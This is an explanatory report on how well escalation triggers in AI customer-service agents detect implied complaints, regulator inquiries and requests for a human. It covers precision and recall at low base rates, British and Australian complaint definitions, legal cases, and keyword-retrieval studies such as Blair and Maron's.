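# How reliably do natural-language escalation triggers work when users rephrase or try to evade them?

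## What is an escalation trigger, and what does it mean for one to be reliable?

An AI customer-service agent is a program that answers a company's customers by chat, email or phone. It uses a large language model, a system that learned to write replies from a very large body of text. Many agents can also act, for instance by changing a booking or paying a refund. The company gives the agent written instructions, including when to stop answering and escalate the conversation, which means passing it to a person or a specialist team.

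*To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) gives an example of an escalation instruction from Intercom, whose agent Fin serves other businesses' customers: "Escalate immediately if the user expresses anger about billing". The escalation condition here is that a user is angry about billing. The escalation trigger is the mechanism that decides whether the condition holds and starts the transfer. Two businesses can write the same condition and use quite different triggers to detect it. Because the condition concerns what a customer means, the trigger has to infer whether it holds from the customer's words alone.

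Escalation is routine, at least where the agent is new. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that handled only standardised customer issues in an August 2024 trial on Alibaba's shopping platform, Taobao. Of the 11,069 agent-handled chats they analysed, the agent finished 35.0% without help. Monitoring software passed 52.7% to a human worker, and workers stepped into the other 12.3% on their own judgement.

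### One message and four ways to decide

Suppose a bank has adopted the billing rule, and a customer writes: "Third month running you've helped yourselves to that fee. Lovely." Any clerk would see that the customer is angry. But the message contains no word for anger, and "lovely" is a word of praise.

A keyword trigger fires when listed words or text patterns appear. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one as part of Contact Lens, its software for analysing customer calls, chats and emails. AWS's *Create Contact Lens rules using the Connect Customer admin website* explains that a business can enter words or phrases and choose between an exact match, a pattern match and a looser match on meaning. An exact match requires every word of at least one listed phrase, so "we value your business" counts as present only if all four words are. A bank that lists "furious", "unacceptable" and "complaint"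 would miss the message about the fee. Adding "fee" to the list would catch that message, but also every polite question about what the fee is for. Mazza and Levi (2026) write in *SCOPE*, a paper on turning written policies into programs, that word lists cost almost nothing to run and always give the same result for the same text, but are "blind to anything their patterns do not literally contain".

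A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each conversation a score for the condition. Intercom's current router for Fin is mainly of this type. The trigger alerts the bank only when the score is above a chosen threshold. If the fee message scores 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, the trigger fires with a threshold of 0.3 but not with one of 0.5. The score depends on the training examples, so if few of them were sarcastic, "Lovely" would probably score low.

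An LLM judge is a large language model that receives the written condition and the conversation and returns a verdict. In the natural-language option in Contact Lens, the business writes a statement such as "customer called to cancel their account", and generative AI checks the transcript against it. Weav, which makes customer-service agents, describes a similar component that it calls a classifier. Before the agent replies, this separate AI step compares the customer's message with the business's plain-language rules in order and picks the first that "clearly relates". Weav advises against the one-word rule "Complaints", because almost any negative message could match it, and against a rule that looks for the word "manager", because "I'll ask my manager" would trigger it.

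A judge of this kind would probably get the fee message right, but its accuracy also depends on how much of the conversation it receives. Weav's check covers only the latest customer message. If the customer had named the fee first and then sent "Third month running. Lovely." as a separate message, the text being checked would not mention billing. Some conditions cannot be checked without the earlier messages. For example, one of Mazza and Levi's test tasks requires escalation once a customer has raised the same unresolved request three times, verbatim or rephrased.

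With in-line detection, the agent that answers the user also decides whether to escalate, without a separate judge. Twilio's *Escalate to a human agent* tells developers to write the escalation conditions into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and to give the model a handoff tool. For the fee message, the model either calls the tool or writes an answer, perhaps an apology and an explanation of the fee. If it writes an answer, there is no recorded verdict of "condition not met", so a miss looks like any other polite reply. The guide's suggested test is to phone or text the agent and ask for a human, which is about the easiest case for a trigger to detect.

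### The user's situation and the agent's doubt

An agent may hand a conversation to a person for two different reasons. Condition-based escalation applies when the user's situation requires a person, no matter how well the agent could answer, while uncertainty-based escalation applies when the agent may be wrong.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) models the second with an agent that makes a prediction and estimates the probability p that it is correct. Acting on a wrong prediction costs c_w, and asking a human costs a smaller amount, c_l. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − p) × c_w, and the agent should escalate when this exceeds c_l, which happens when p is below 1 − c_l/c_w. For example, if a mistake costs four times as much as asking a human, the agent should escalate when its confidence is below 75%.

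That calculation doesn't include the customer's state. The agent may be 99% sure why the bank charged the fee, and be correct, while the customer is furious. It should then answer under the cost rule but hand over under the billing rule. The two reasons for handing over also call for different evidence when somebody checks the system afterwards. For the first, the reviewer needs to know whether the agent's answer was right, and for the second, whether the customer's situation fell under the rule.

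Commercial products offer both kinds of escalation, sometimes in one list. Twilio's sample prompt puts "You cannot resolve the customer's issue after two attempts" next to "The customer expresses frustration or dissatisfaction". Intercom separates them more. According to *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, businesses describe conditions in plain language, and a separate setting makes Fin ask a human colleague for input when its confidence falls below a chosen level. Alibaba ran one monitor for signs of frustration and another for requests beyond what the agent could handle. In Wang and colleagues' data, the frustration monitor accounted for 8.6% of chats and the other for 44.1%. The causes overlap in practice, because an agent that keeps failing makes people angry. This report is about condition-based escalation.

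### A bank with 500 complaints in 100,000 conversations

Suppose the bank's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month, and 500 of them contain an implied complaint, meaning dissatisfaction that calls for a response although the customer never labels it a complaint. (Take it as given for now that the bank and its regulator agree on which 500 these are.) The base rate, the share of all conversations in which the condition holds, is then 0.5%. The bank's trigger produces these results:

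| | Trigger fires | Trigger stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied complaint | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| No complaint | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,295 | 98,705 | 100,000 |

Of the conversations that meet the condition, recall is the share that the trigger catches, here 300 of 500, or 60%. The other 200 are missed cases. Of the conversations that don't meet the condition, specificity is the share that the trigger doesn't flag, here 98,505 of 99,500, or 99%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 300 of 1,295, or about 23%.

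Even with a specificity of 99%, about three in four of the trigger's alarms are false because the base rate of complaints is low. One per cent of the harmless conversations is more than all the complaints together. If half of the 100,000 conversations were complaints, the same trigger, with the same recall and specificity, would raise 30,000 correct alarms and 500 false ones, giving a precision of 98%. A vendor who tests on a set made up half of complaints can truthfully report that figure, but the bank will still see a precision of 23%.

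Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the figure that people quote most readily and the one that helps least here. The bank's trigger has an accuracy of 98.8%. A trigger that never fires gets 99.5%, because it is right about every one of the 99,500 conversations without a complaint. In general:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × specificity

With the bank's numbers, recall has a weight of 0.005 in accuracy, so going from catching no complaints to catching all of them would raise accuracy by only half a percentage point. A trigger that caught all 500 at the same specificity would be 99.0% accurate, which is still lower than the accuracy of the trigger that does nothing. For the same reason, the accuracy of over 98% that Yarullin reports for the conversations Fin's router handles doesn't show how many customers who needed a person did not get one.

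*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) uses two sets of twenty cases to show that precision falls when positives are rarer. One set has ten positives and ten negatives, and the other has five positives and fifteen negatives. A classifier with 60% recall and 60% specificity is 60% accurate on both sets, but its precision drops from 60% on the first to 33% on the second. The imbalance in the second set is only three to one, compared with 199 to one for the bank.

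### Why nobody notices the misses

Staff review the 995 false alarms, about 33 a day, and complain about the trigger when they find, for example, a customer who wanted a card limit explained. They don't see the 200 missed cases, because the agent replied to those customers and their conversations are among the 98,705 that the trigger didn't flag.

Medicine calls the same problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, gives the example of the blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a cut-off, so they have little information on how many men below it have the disease. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, calculating from the checked cases alone makes sensitivity, the medical name for recall, too high and specificity too low. If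 the bank's staff review only the 1,295 alarms, they find 300 complaints, all of which the trigger caught, and compute a recall of 100%. The other 995 alarms are conversations without a complaint, all wrongly flagged, so the staff compute a specificity of zero.

Ordinary dashboards do little to reveal missed escalations. Intercom advises businesses to track the number of escalated conversations, the escalation rate and the reason for each escalation, but these metrics cover only escalations that happened. A falling rate may mean that the agent is solving more problems or that the trigger is missing more conversations it should escalate. Businesses also have an incentive to narrow their triggers. Intercom devotes a section of its page to reducing *unnecessary* escalations and warns that broad instructions lead to more escalations and fewer conversations that its agent, Fin, resolves alone.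 This is sensible advice for managing workload, but the metrics don't measure how many necessary escalations a narrower rule misses.

Recall counts a conversation as caught however late the alarm fires, even though an alarm is of little use once the customer has given up. In the Taobao experiment, the frustration monitor tended to fire late in a chat. Customers in those chats rated the service 0.93 points lower, on a five-point scale, than customers in comparable chats that a human had handled throughout. Where workers had stepped in on their own initiative, usually earlier, the gap was 0.52 points. Workers chose which chats to enter, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

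### What "reliable" has to cover

People who call a trigger reliable may mean any of three things, and a trigger can have one of these properties without the others.

The most basic kind of reliability is high recall on ordinary traffic, with few enough false alarms for staff to handle. The bank's 60% is an average over the wording its customers used that month, so it would change if more of them were sarcastic or wrote in a second language.

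A reliable trigger should also be stable under rewording, so that two customers in the same situation get the same treatment even if one writes tersely and the other at length. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", and consider an agent that succeeds with one and fails with the other untrustworthy for real users. They measure stability by dividing the agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals. For an escalation trigger, an average of this kind can hide changes in which conversations are caught. If someone rewrote all 500 of the bank's complaints without changing their meaning, the trigger might again catch 300. Recall would be unchanged, but the two sets of 300 might share only 100 conversations, in which case 400 of the 500 customers would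 have had the opposite result with the other wording. Stability is of little use on its own, though, because a trigger that never fires is perfectly stable.

The hardest requirement is that a trigger still work when users choose their words to defeat it. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave out such attacks and study only natural variation and accidental faults, which is reasonable because the statistics are different. Ordinary customers hit a trigger's weak spots by chance, at a rate that depends on how they usually speak. A user with a motive can look for a weak spot and then use it every time, so for this user the bank's 60% may as well be zero. A customer who doesn't want a human to look closely at an account has reason to sound content, while one who is tired of the bot has reason to sound enraged. Forcing an escalation may be easy, since one of Intercom's sample instructions has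 Fin escalate immediately when a customer uses words like "ridiculous" or "waste of time".

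## When does a message count as a complaint or a regulator's inquiry if it does not say so?

The bank's recall of 60% assumes that the bank and its regulator agree on which 500 conversations are complaints. Financial regulators publish definitions meant to settle this, and the definitions are broader than most people would guess. In Britain and Australia, a message that never mentions complaining can still be a complaint, with legal consequences for the bank.

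### The British and Australian definitions

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom. Under the FCA's *complaint* entry in its handbook glossary, a message is a complaint if it has all of these elements:

- It expresses dissatisfaction, orally or in writing, "whether justified or not".
- It comes from a person, or from somebody acting on that person's behalf.
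- It is about a financial service that the firm provided or failed to provide. (Claims management services and decisions about redress also count.)
- It alleges harm to the complainant, whether past or only possible: a loss of money, or distress or inconvenience serious enough to count as "material".
- It relates to an activity, by the firm or one connected with it, that the Financial Ombudsman Service has power to rule on.

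In an ordinary chat with a bank customer, the sender, the subject and the ombudsman's powers are seldom in doubt, so the trigger mainly has to detect dissatisfaction and an allegation of harm. If an agent looks up a disputed fee and politely explains that the bank charged it correctly, the customer's message can still be a complaint, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the customer is right.

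The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) uses a different test, which doesn't require the customer to allege any loss. ASIC's *Regulatory Guide 271* (2020), which has applied since October 2021, takes its definition from a national standard. A complaint is an expression of dissatisfaction to or about an organisation, concerning its products, services, staff or handling of an earlier complaint, "where a response or resolution is explicitly or implicitly expected or legally required". The expectation is explicit if the customer clearly asks for a response, and implicit if the way the customer raises the matter implies a reasonable expectation that the firm will reply or act. The customer doesn't have to write anything down or use the word "complaint" or "dispute". Survey feedback doesn't count as a complaint, nor does a report meant only to bring something to the firm's attention,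 such as a damaged cash machine.

ASIC spelled out the point about vocabulary because some firms were excluding complaints that customers had not put in writing or had not described with the word "complaint". It found this through consumer research and visits to five large financial groups, according to its *Response to submissions on CP 311 Internal dispute resolution* (2020). Those firms were in effect using a keyword trigger with one word on the list. Consumer groups added that firms relabelled complaints as "feedback" or "inquiries". Industry bodies asked for more guidance on when a customer implicitly expects a response, and many respondents wanted an exhaustive list of what is and isn't a complaint. ASIC replied that the nature of complaints made such a list impossible, so developers writing an escalation condition can't copy one from the regulator.

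A complaint also remains a complaint if the firm fixes the problem at once. AdviserVoice's *Think your clients aren't complaining?* (2026) gives the example of a client who phones to dispute a fee and an adviser who corrects the error during the call. The firm may not owe the client a formal written response, but it must still record the complaint. This is a problem for an AI agent that can pay refunds, because the complaints it resolves immediately may go unrecorded.

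### Six messages to the bank

People often use a sentence to do something other than what its grammatical form suggests. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" is making a request, although the words are a question about ability. The philosopher John Searle called these indirect speech acts. A sentence can also presuppose something, which means taking it for granted without asserting it. A customer who asks when the second £35 will come back presupposes that the bank took £35 twice.

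The table applies both definitions to six invented messages. All six concern the bank's own services, so only the disputed elements appear.

| Message | Dissatisfaction (both countries) | Loss, distress or inconvenience (UK) | Response expected (Australia) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to complain. You took the £35 fee twice and I want one back." | Stated | Stated | Stated | Complaint in both |
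| "Third month running you've helped yourselves to that fee. Lovely." | Inferred from the sarcasm | Inferred from the fee | Inferred | Complaint in both |
| "Hi, could you tell me when the second £35 will be back in my account? Thanks!" | Inferred, if present | Presupposed | Stated | Depends on what came before |
| "The man at your counter was short with me this morning. I'd like an apology." | Stated | Missing, or weakly inferred | Stated | Complaint in Australia, doubtful in the UK |
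| "Looking back, I'd have been better off without the fixed rate." | Missing | Stated, but with hindsight | Missing | Complaint in neither |
| "The screen on your Bridge Street cash machine is cracked, just so you know." | Missing | Missing | Missing | Complaint in neither |

The polite question about the second £35 is the hardest to classify. If the bank has just explained that a temporary hold on the card will lapse by Thursday, the customer is probably asking only about timing. If the customer has already asked twice, the same words express dissatisfaction with the delay. AdviserVoice describes a client who has had to chase one request three times as "almost certainly" complaining. A trigger that checks only the latest message, as Weav's does, has to classify both situations the same way because the text is identical.

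The two countries would treat the message about the counter clerk differently. The customer wants an apology, which is enough in Australia, but a curt clerk hardly causes *material* distress. A bank that operates in both countries therefore needs a more specific escalation condition than "The customer is complaining". It could write one condition for each country, or use the wider one everywhere and accept more handovers.

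### Criticism that is not a complaint

A remark similar to the one about the fixed rate reached the Court of Appeal in London in *Davis v Lloyds Bank* (Lewison, 2021). Clive Davis bought two interest rate swaps from Lloyds, in 2002 and 2005. Swaps of this kind protect a borrower against changes in interest rates. Under an arrangement with the FCA, the bank reviewed the sales and offered compensation for both. Davis accepted the basic offer for the first swap, rejected the one for the second and sued. The court first had to decide whether he had ever made a complaint about the sale, as the FCA's rules define one, and it held that he had not.

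Davis had written of being "better off" without the swap and of having bought the wrong product. The court reasoned, in a passage quoted by the legal publisher Mondaq, that the swap was meant to deal with the risk that rates would move. Rates then moved the wrong way and left Davis poorer than without the swap, but in the court's view saying so was a comment on net worth, not an objection to the sale. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the remarks as "no more than statements of fact in hindsight", which Davis made while accepting the bank's invitation to a review.

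The court's test was "what meaning would be conveyed to a reasonable recipient", and it gave great weight to context. A complaint may run over several communications, but the court did not allow one to be assembled from a "mosaic of acontextual statements". That rules out a trigger that adds up negative remarks from different parts of a chat until the total passes a threshold.

Osborne Clarke calls the facts of the case somewhat unusual, and few of the bank's customers will be writing during a compensation review. A cautious bank would probably escalate the fixed-rate remark anyway, since an unnecessary handover takes only a few minutes of somebody's time. More generally, whether a message is a complaint depends on what a reasonable recipient would notice in the messages and their context, even if noticing it takes some skill. A furious customer who shows no sign of anger has therefore not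 complained.

### When the person asking may be a regulator

"A regulator is asking" is a different sort of condition. It holds if the sender has a public office and is acting in that role, which are facts about the sender that the words may or may not reveal. Suppose the bank receives these messages:

- "I'm in the supervision team at the Financial Conduct Authority. Please send us your overdraft complaint figures for the third quarter by Friday."
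- "Following Tuesday's call with your compliance people, we still need the Q3 overdraft complaints, split by branch."
- "Hi, what happens if I go a few pounds over my limit?"

In the first message, the sender states the office, the role and the request, so even a keyword trigger would catch it. The second message, from a colleague of the same official, doesn't name the office, so a reader has to infer it from the mention of compliance staff and the kind of data requested. An LLM judge might make that inference, but a keyword list containing "regulator", "FCA" and "investigation" would miss the message.

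A fraudster who wants the bank's records can sound official by copying the first message word for word. It is impossible to tell the copy from the original by the text alone, so the trigger should fire on both. A person can then check the sender's identity before the bank releases anything, for instance by calling the regulator back on a published number.

The question about going over the limit comes from an undercover test shopper, an official who poses as a customer to see what customers are told. Here the trigger has nothing to work with. By Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on a probability:

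odds of a shopper after reading = odds before reading × P(text | shopper) / P(text | customer)

If the shopper writes exactly as a customer would, the two probabilities on the right are equal and the ratio is 1. With 10 shoppers among the bank's 100,000 monthly conversations, the chance that a given conversation comes from a shopper is 1 in 10,000, and reading it doesn't change that. Any trigger that relies on the text will flag the same share of shoppers as of ordinary customers, so to catch nine shoppers in ten, it would have to escalate nine conversations in ten. Neither a better model nor an experienced clerk would improve on this. Real shoppers may be recognizable, for example because they all use the same script, but a regulator can correct that.

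The bank can avoid most of the difficulty by basing the condition on what the sender asks for, which the agent can see in the text. Instead of "A regulator is asking", the condition could read "Anyone asks for complaint statistics, internal policies, records about other customers, or a statement of whether the bank complies with a rule." This covers both the official who omits the expected vocabulary and the impostor, without requiring the agent to judge who is genuine. It will also send some journalists and students to the compliance team, which is tolerable and perhaps even desirable. It rightly leaves out the shopper who asks about overdrafts, because the shopper wants to know what the agent tells customers and should get the same reply as a customer.

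Software can look beyond the text for signs that a user is an official. In March 2017 Mike Isaac reported in *The New York Times* that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify city officials who were trying to catch its drivers. In Portland, Oregon, where Uber had started operating in 2014 without the city's permission, inspectors posed as ordinary riders. Uber looked for accounts that repeatedly opened the app near government offices and for payment cards linked to institutions such as police credit unions. People it tagged saw nonexistent cars in the app or could not get a ride. Uber at first defended the tool as protection against users who broke its terms of service, including people who might attack drivers. Within days it said it would stop using Greyball against local regulators. The US Justice Department later opened a criminal investigation.

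A bank that sent suspected test shoppers to its best staff would be doing something milder, because it would lie to nobody and the extra care arguably does no harm. But the inspection would then measure a service that customers don't receive, and it would no longer help the customers with the worst experiences. This objection doesn't apply to officials who identify themselves, since they are asking to be treated as officials.

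### Asking for a person

Requests for a human are usually the easiest condition to detect, and from 1 January 2027 California will require large businesses to respond to them (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). Under the statute (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026), businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue must offer a simple way to request a human agent during business hours. When a customer uses it, the business must make a good faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to schedule an appointment within one business day. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under the act.

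The process starts with a customer's request, but the statute doesn't define which words count as one. A business meets the duty to offer a route if customers can ask through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". "Agent, please" is plainly a request. Most people would also understand "Is there anyone there I can talk to?" as a request, although it is phrased as a yes-or-no question. "I'm not explaining this to a robot again" is less certain, since the customer may be about to leave.

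Because that list uses the word "or", a company with a clearly marked "speak to a person" button can argue that the button is the route and that remarks typed into the chat don't start the clock. A company whose customers can reach a person only by asking the agent can't argue this, and if the agent misses a request, nobody makes the 15-minute effort. One miss is unlikely to be a violation, because commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance satisfy the good faith requirement. A company that knew its trigger recognised only the word "agent" would have a harder time showing good faith. An earlier version of the bill also required a process for complaints from customers who could not get help from a person. That would have left a record of missed requests, but the legislature dropped the requirement.

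New York City proposed rules of its own on 20 October 2026. They would require businesses to disclose automated customer service. They would also require businesses to give customers the option of talking to a person, as Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, writes that customers would reach a person through a single step such as "Press 0" or "say agent", though a business could offer an alternative such as a callback when nobody is free or the queue is unreasonably long. With a fixed command, the system doesn't have to infer that a customer wants a person, but customers who don't know the command will still ask in their own words.

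The city would also have businesses count, at least once a year, how many automated interactions were resolved without a transfer and how many involved a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. Some of those returning customers will be people whose request the trigger missed the first time. Brinsa points out that the count omits anyone who gave up and did not return.

### When human reviewers disagree

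People classify the same message differently even when they have a definition. AdviserVoice reports that when ASIC examined licensed firms suspected of under-reporting in 2025, some believed they had to report only serious complaints, claims for compensation or matters they could not resolve immediately. The Financial Advice Association Australia warned that firms might record the same expression of dissatisfaction differently, which would make their published complaint numbers hard to compare.

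The same difficulty affects recall, because somebody has to decide which conversations belong in the denominator. Suppose two trained reviewers each read all 100,000 of the bank's conversations. The first marks 500 as complaints and the second marks 560, and they agree on 400 of these. The trigger's alarms stay exactly as they were:

| Which conversations count as complaints | Number | Caught by the trigger | Recall |
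|---|---|---|---|
| Those marked by both reviewers | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Those marked by the first reviewer | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Those marked by the second reviewer | 560 | 304 | 54% |
| Those marked by either reviewer | 660 | 324 | 49% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is what one would expect if the trigger does best on clear cases. The trigger looks better than it is when only the complaints that both reviewers marked are counted. That count seems rigorous, but it leaves out many of the indirect messages that the bank was worried about. The reviewers' overall rate of agreement doesn't reveal the problem, because they agree on 99.7% of conversations, nearly all of them harmless, but on only 61% of those that at least one of them marked.

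Disagreement between reviewers also limits the recall a trigger can score. A trigger that copied the first reviewer perfectly would have a recall of only 71% by the second reviewer's labels. A vendor's claim to have raised recall from 60% to 63% therefore means little unless both figures use the same labelling rules. The bank can reduce the disagreement by giving its reviewers a rule for doubtful cases. ASIC expects firms to take "a proactive approach to identifying complaints", which suggests counting doubtful cases as complaints. Statistical corrections for reviewers' mistakes can also help, but they assume that each conversation has a right answer, and the polite question about the second £35 may not have one.

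## How much do keyword triggers miss?

The Court of Appeal asked what a reasonable recipient would understand from Davis's messages, but a keyword trigger only looks for listed words and patterns. Two studies 41 years apart found very different miss rates. In the first, lawyers who searched a large collection for evidence missed about four-fifths of it. In the second, a purpose-built list missed 14% of the suicide-related messages that a group of teenagers typed on their phones.

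### How a word list works

The simplest keyword list contains whole words. Most software also accepts word stems, so that one entry covers several forms. Salton's *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986) gives the example of "analy", which matches "analyst", "analysis" and "analyzer". Stems can also match unrelated words. If a bank enters "fee*", where the asterisk stands for any ending, it will catch "fees" but also "feel" and "feedback". A proximity condition requires two terms to appear within a set number of words of each other, and an exclusion cancels a match in certain phrases.

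Lawyers combine these devices when they search company files. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) describes a mock negotiation over a request for studies of indoor air quality and health. The defendant's side proposed a narrow search for "health effect" close to "air quality". The plaintiff's side wanted every document that mentioned research and either air quality or health. They agreed to search for documents that contain "research" or a word beginning with "scien" or "stud", and that also have "air quality" within 15 words of "health".

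A first list for the bank's complaints might look like this:

- complain*
- disgust*
- unacceptable
- charge*, fee or fees, within five words of again, twice, wrong* or refund*
- exclusion: ignore complain* directly after "no"

The exclusion is there for customers who write "No complaints, thanks". Six invented messages show how the list performs:

| Message | What the trigger does | Result |
|---|---|---|
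| "I'm disgusted. You charged me twice for one card." | Fires on two entries | Correct alarm |
| "Third month running you've helped yourselves to that fee. Lovely." | Finds "fee" but none of the words it needs nearby | Missed case |
| "I want to make a complant. Your machine kept my card and I missed my train." | Finds nothing, because of the spelling | Missed case |
| "No complaints about the staff, but I've been waiting for my refund since May." | Finds "complaints" and cancels it | Missed case |
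| "I'm off work with a stomach complaint. Can I move my loan payment?" | Fires on "complaint" | False alarm |
| "Will you charge me again if I order a second card?" | Fires on "charge" near "again" | False alarm |

A keyword list is cheap to run, repeatable and easy to inspect. Anyone at the bank can see why it produced each of these results. Staff can add "complant", rerun the list on last month's conversations and see exactly which verdicts change. But each repair is small, and some introduce new errors. Deleting the exclusion, for example, would catch the customer who is waiting for a refund, but it would also flag everyone who writes to say they have no complaints.

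### Lawyers who found a fifth of the evidence

The founding study of what keywords miss is Blair and Maron (1985), *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. It measured how many of the relevant documents the defence could find in a lawsuit over the construction of BART, the rail system around San Francisco. The city was suing the contractors, and one of them kept just under 40,000 documents, representing about 350,000 pages, in STAIRS, a search system from IBM.

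Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned each request into searches and sent back what they found, and the lawyer rated every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. The lawyers could ask for unlimited further searches. A request closed only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning the lawyer believed they included more than 75% of the relevant documents.

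Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. This was hard because a typical request had only 100 to 200 relevant documents, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the collection. Blair (1996) recalls in *STAIRS Redux* that a random sample of the whole collection turned up no missed documents. He and Maron therefore sampled from sets that nearly matched the original search, such as documents with three of its four terms. The lawyers rated these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their own search results.

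Eleven requests served as checks on the method. Over the other 40, mean precision was 79% and mean recall was 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. These recall figures are upper limits, because any relevant documents outside the sampled sets would lower them. Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, puts recall for vital documents higher, at 48%, but the lawyers had said they needed all of them.

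Like the bank's staff, who see the alarms but not the misses, the lawyers saw only the documents the searches found. About four in five of these were relevant, so the system seemed to work. Blair tested whether the lawyers were mistaking precision for recall and found evidence against this, because they sometimes asked for more searching even when every document in the first batch was relevant. The paralegals were not to blame for the low recall. When a lawyer repeated five of the searches at the terminal, recall averaged 15%, against 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be chance.

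Blair and Maron say the searches missed documents because a searcher can't foresee the words other people will use. The lawyers wanted everything about a particular accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the relevant names. Critics of the company used that word, but people who had been involved, and were perhaps at fault, wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting on the subject opened with "We all know why we're here".

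Searches for technical terms also missed documents. "Trap correction" also appeared as the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing these alternative names and stopped only because they ran out of time. For another request, the searchers had used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. Searches also missed documents with misspellings such as "guage". Other documents used more specific terms than the lawyers did, listing girders and beams, for example, when the search was for "steel quantity".

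### Would a broader search have found more?

Part of the lawyers' problem does not apply to a complaint list. A single word could return more than 10,000 documents, so the paralegals had to require several words at once, and each added requirement lowers recall. In Blair and Maron's example, a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a useful word that appears in 70% of the relevant documents, so that word alone finds 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of them on average. A second word, with chances of 50% and 60%, finds 30%. If the chances are independent, a search that requires both words finds only 0.42 × 0.30 = 12.6%.

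A complaint list normally fires on any one of its entries. Used as alternatives, the same two words would catch 1 − (0.58 × 0.70) = 59%. The lawyers' 20% is therefore probably too low for a long list of alternatives, although a long list will also raise more false alarms.

Salton, a leading researcher in text retrieval, did not dispute the 20% recall but argued that it was normal for a precise search. He compared it with Medlars, a medical literature service where human experts had indexed more than 700,000 documents. Its narrowest searches had 19% recall and 80% precision, almost exactly the lawyers' result. Its average searches had 58% recall and 50% precision. Its broadest had 89% recall and 20% precision, but searchers had to look through 500 to 600 documents. Salton also complained that Blair and Maron preferred human indexing to full-text search without having compared the two.

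Blair and Maron (1990), in *Full-text information retrieval*, replied to Salton point by point. Blair later reported that internal tests at the legal publisher Westlaw and Dabney's study of court decisions had found similarly poor recall. Much of the dispute was about whether human indexers do better than software, which matters little here. Salton's trade-off is relevant because the bank already tolerates a precision of 23%, close to that of the broadest Medlars searches. But Medlars reached 89% recall on documents that experts had labeled with standard subject terms, whereas customers' messages have no label such as "complaint" when the trigger checks them.

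Accepting more false alarms doesn't guarantee high recall either. In a 2007 exercise on nearly seven million documents from tobacco litigation, Oard and colleagues estimated that searches negotiated like the one on air quality found at most 22% of the relevant documents, and that only 29% of the documents they returned were relevant. Scanning errors in the text made matching harder. But none of the automatic ranking systems that year did better on average when returning the same number of documents. The next year, on broader requests, seven of the ten competing teams had a system with higher recall than the negotiated searches.

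### A list that caught 86%

*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) reports a far better result. An app recorded what participants typed on their phones, from messages to web searches. Trained staff labelled all 171,468 entries from 22 participants aged 13 to 18, with two people coding each entry and a third settling disagreements. They marked 749 entries (0.44%) as suicide-related, close to the bank's base rate of 0.5%.

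The team's purpose-built lexicon, a list of terms and patterns, had a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.57. GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, had the same recall but a precision of 0.36. Each correctly flagged about 640 entries and missed about 110, but the lexicon raised roughly 490 false alarms and the model roughly 1,150.

This is weak evidence about language models in general. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model from July 2024, and far stronger ones were available by 2026. It worked from instructions with eight examples, whereas the researchers had refined their lexicon on 12,000 entries from one of the groups they then tested. The comparison does show that a keyword list can perform about as well as a language model when it is closely tailored to the people who will be writing.

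To fit the lexicon, the team started from published lists and added slang and coded spellings that young people use, such as "kms" for "kill myself" and "unalive". They replaced "hang", which matched "hang out", with longer phrases. They required "OD", for overdose, to be a separate word because it otherwise matched "good". Some terms counted only in pairs. Two older lists that other researchers had developed for crisis and remote mental-health services did worse than both the new lexicon and GPT-4o mini. The team also had an earlier language model correct spelling errors in the validation text, which helped the lexicon somewhat.

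The lexicon did much worse with younger children. Among 30 participants aged 8 to 16, staff found only 34 suicide-related entries in 54,221, a base rate of 0.06%. The lexicon's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.68 to 0.40. Bloom and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lower base rate, which reduced precision. With only 34 positives, the estimate is also rough (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.54).

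The 86% also depends on what the staff counted. They used surrounding messages to settle ambiguities, but they counted a message only if it contained some wording plausibly related to suicide. The figure therefore doesn't reflect any misses among messages whose meaning came entirely from the surrounding conversation. Bloom and colleagues note that the lexicon still missed some references to past attempts that used no explicit term.

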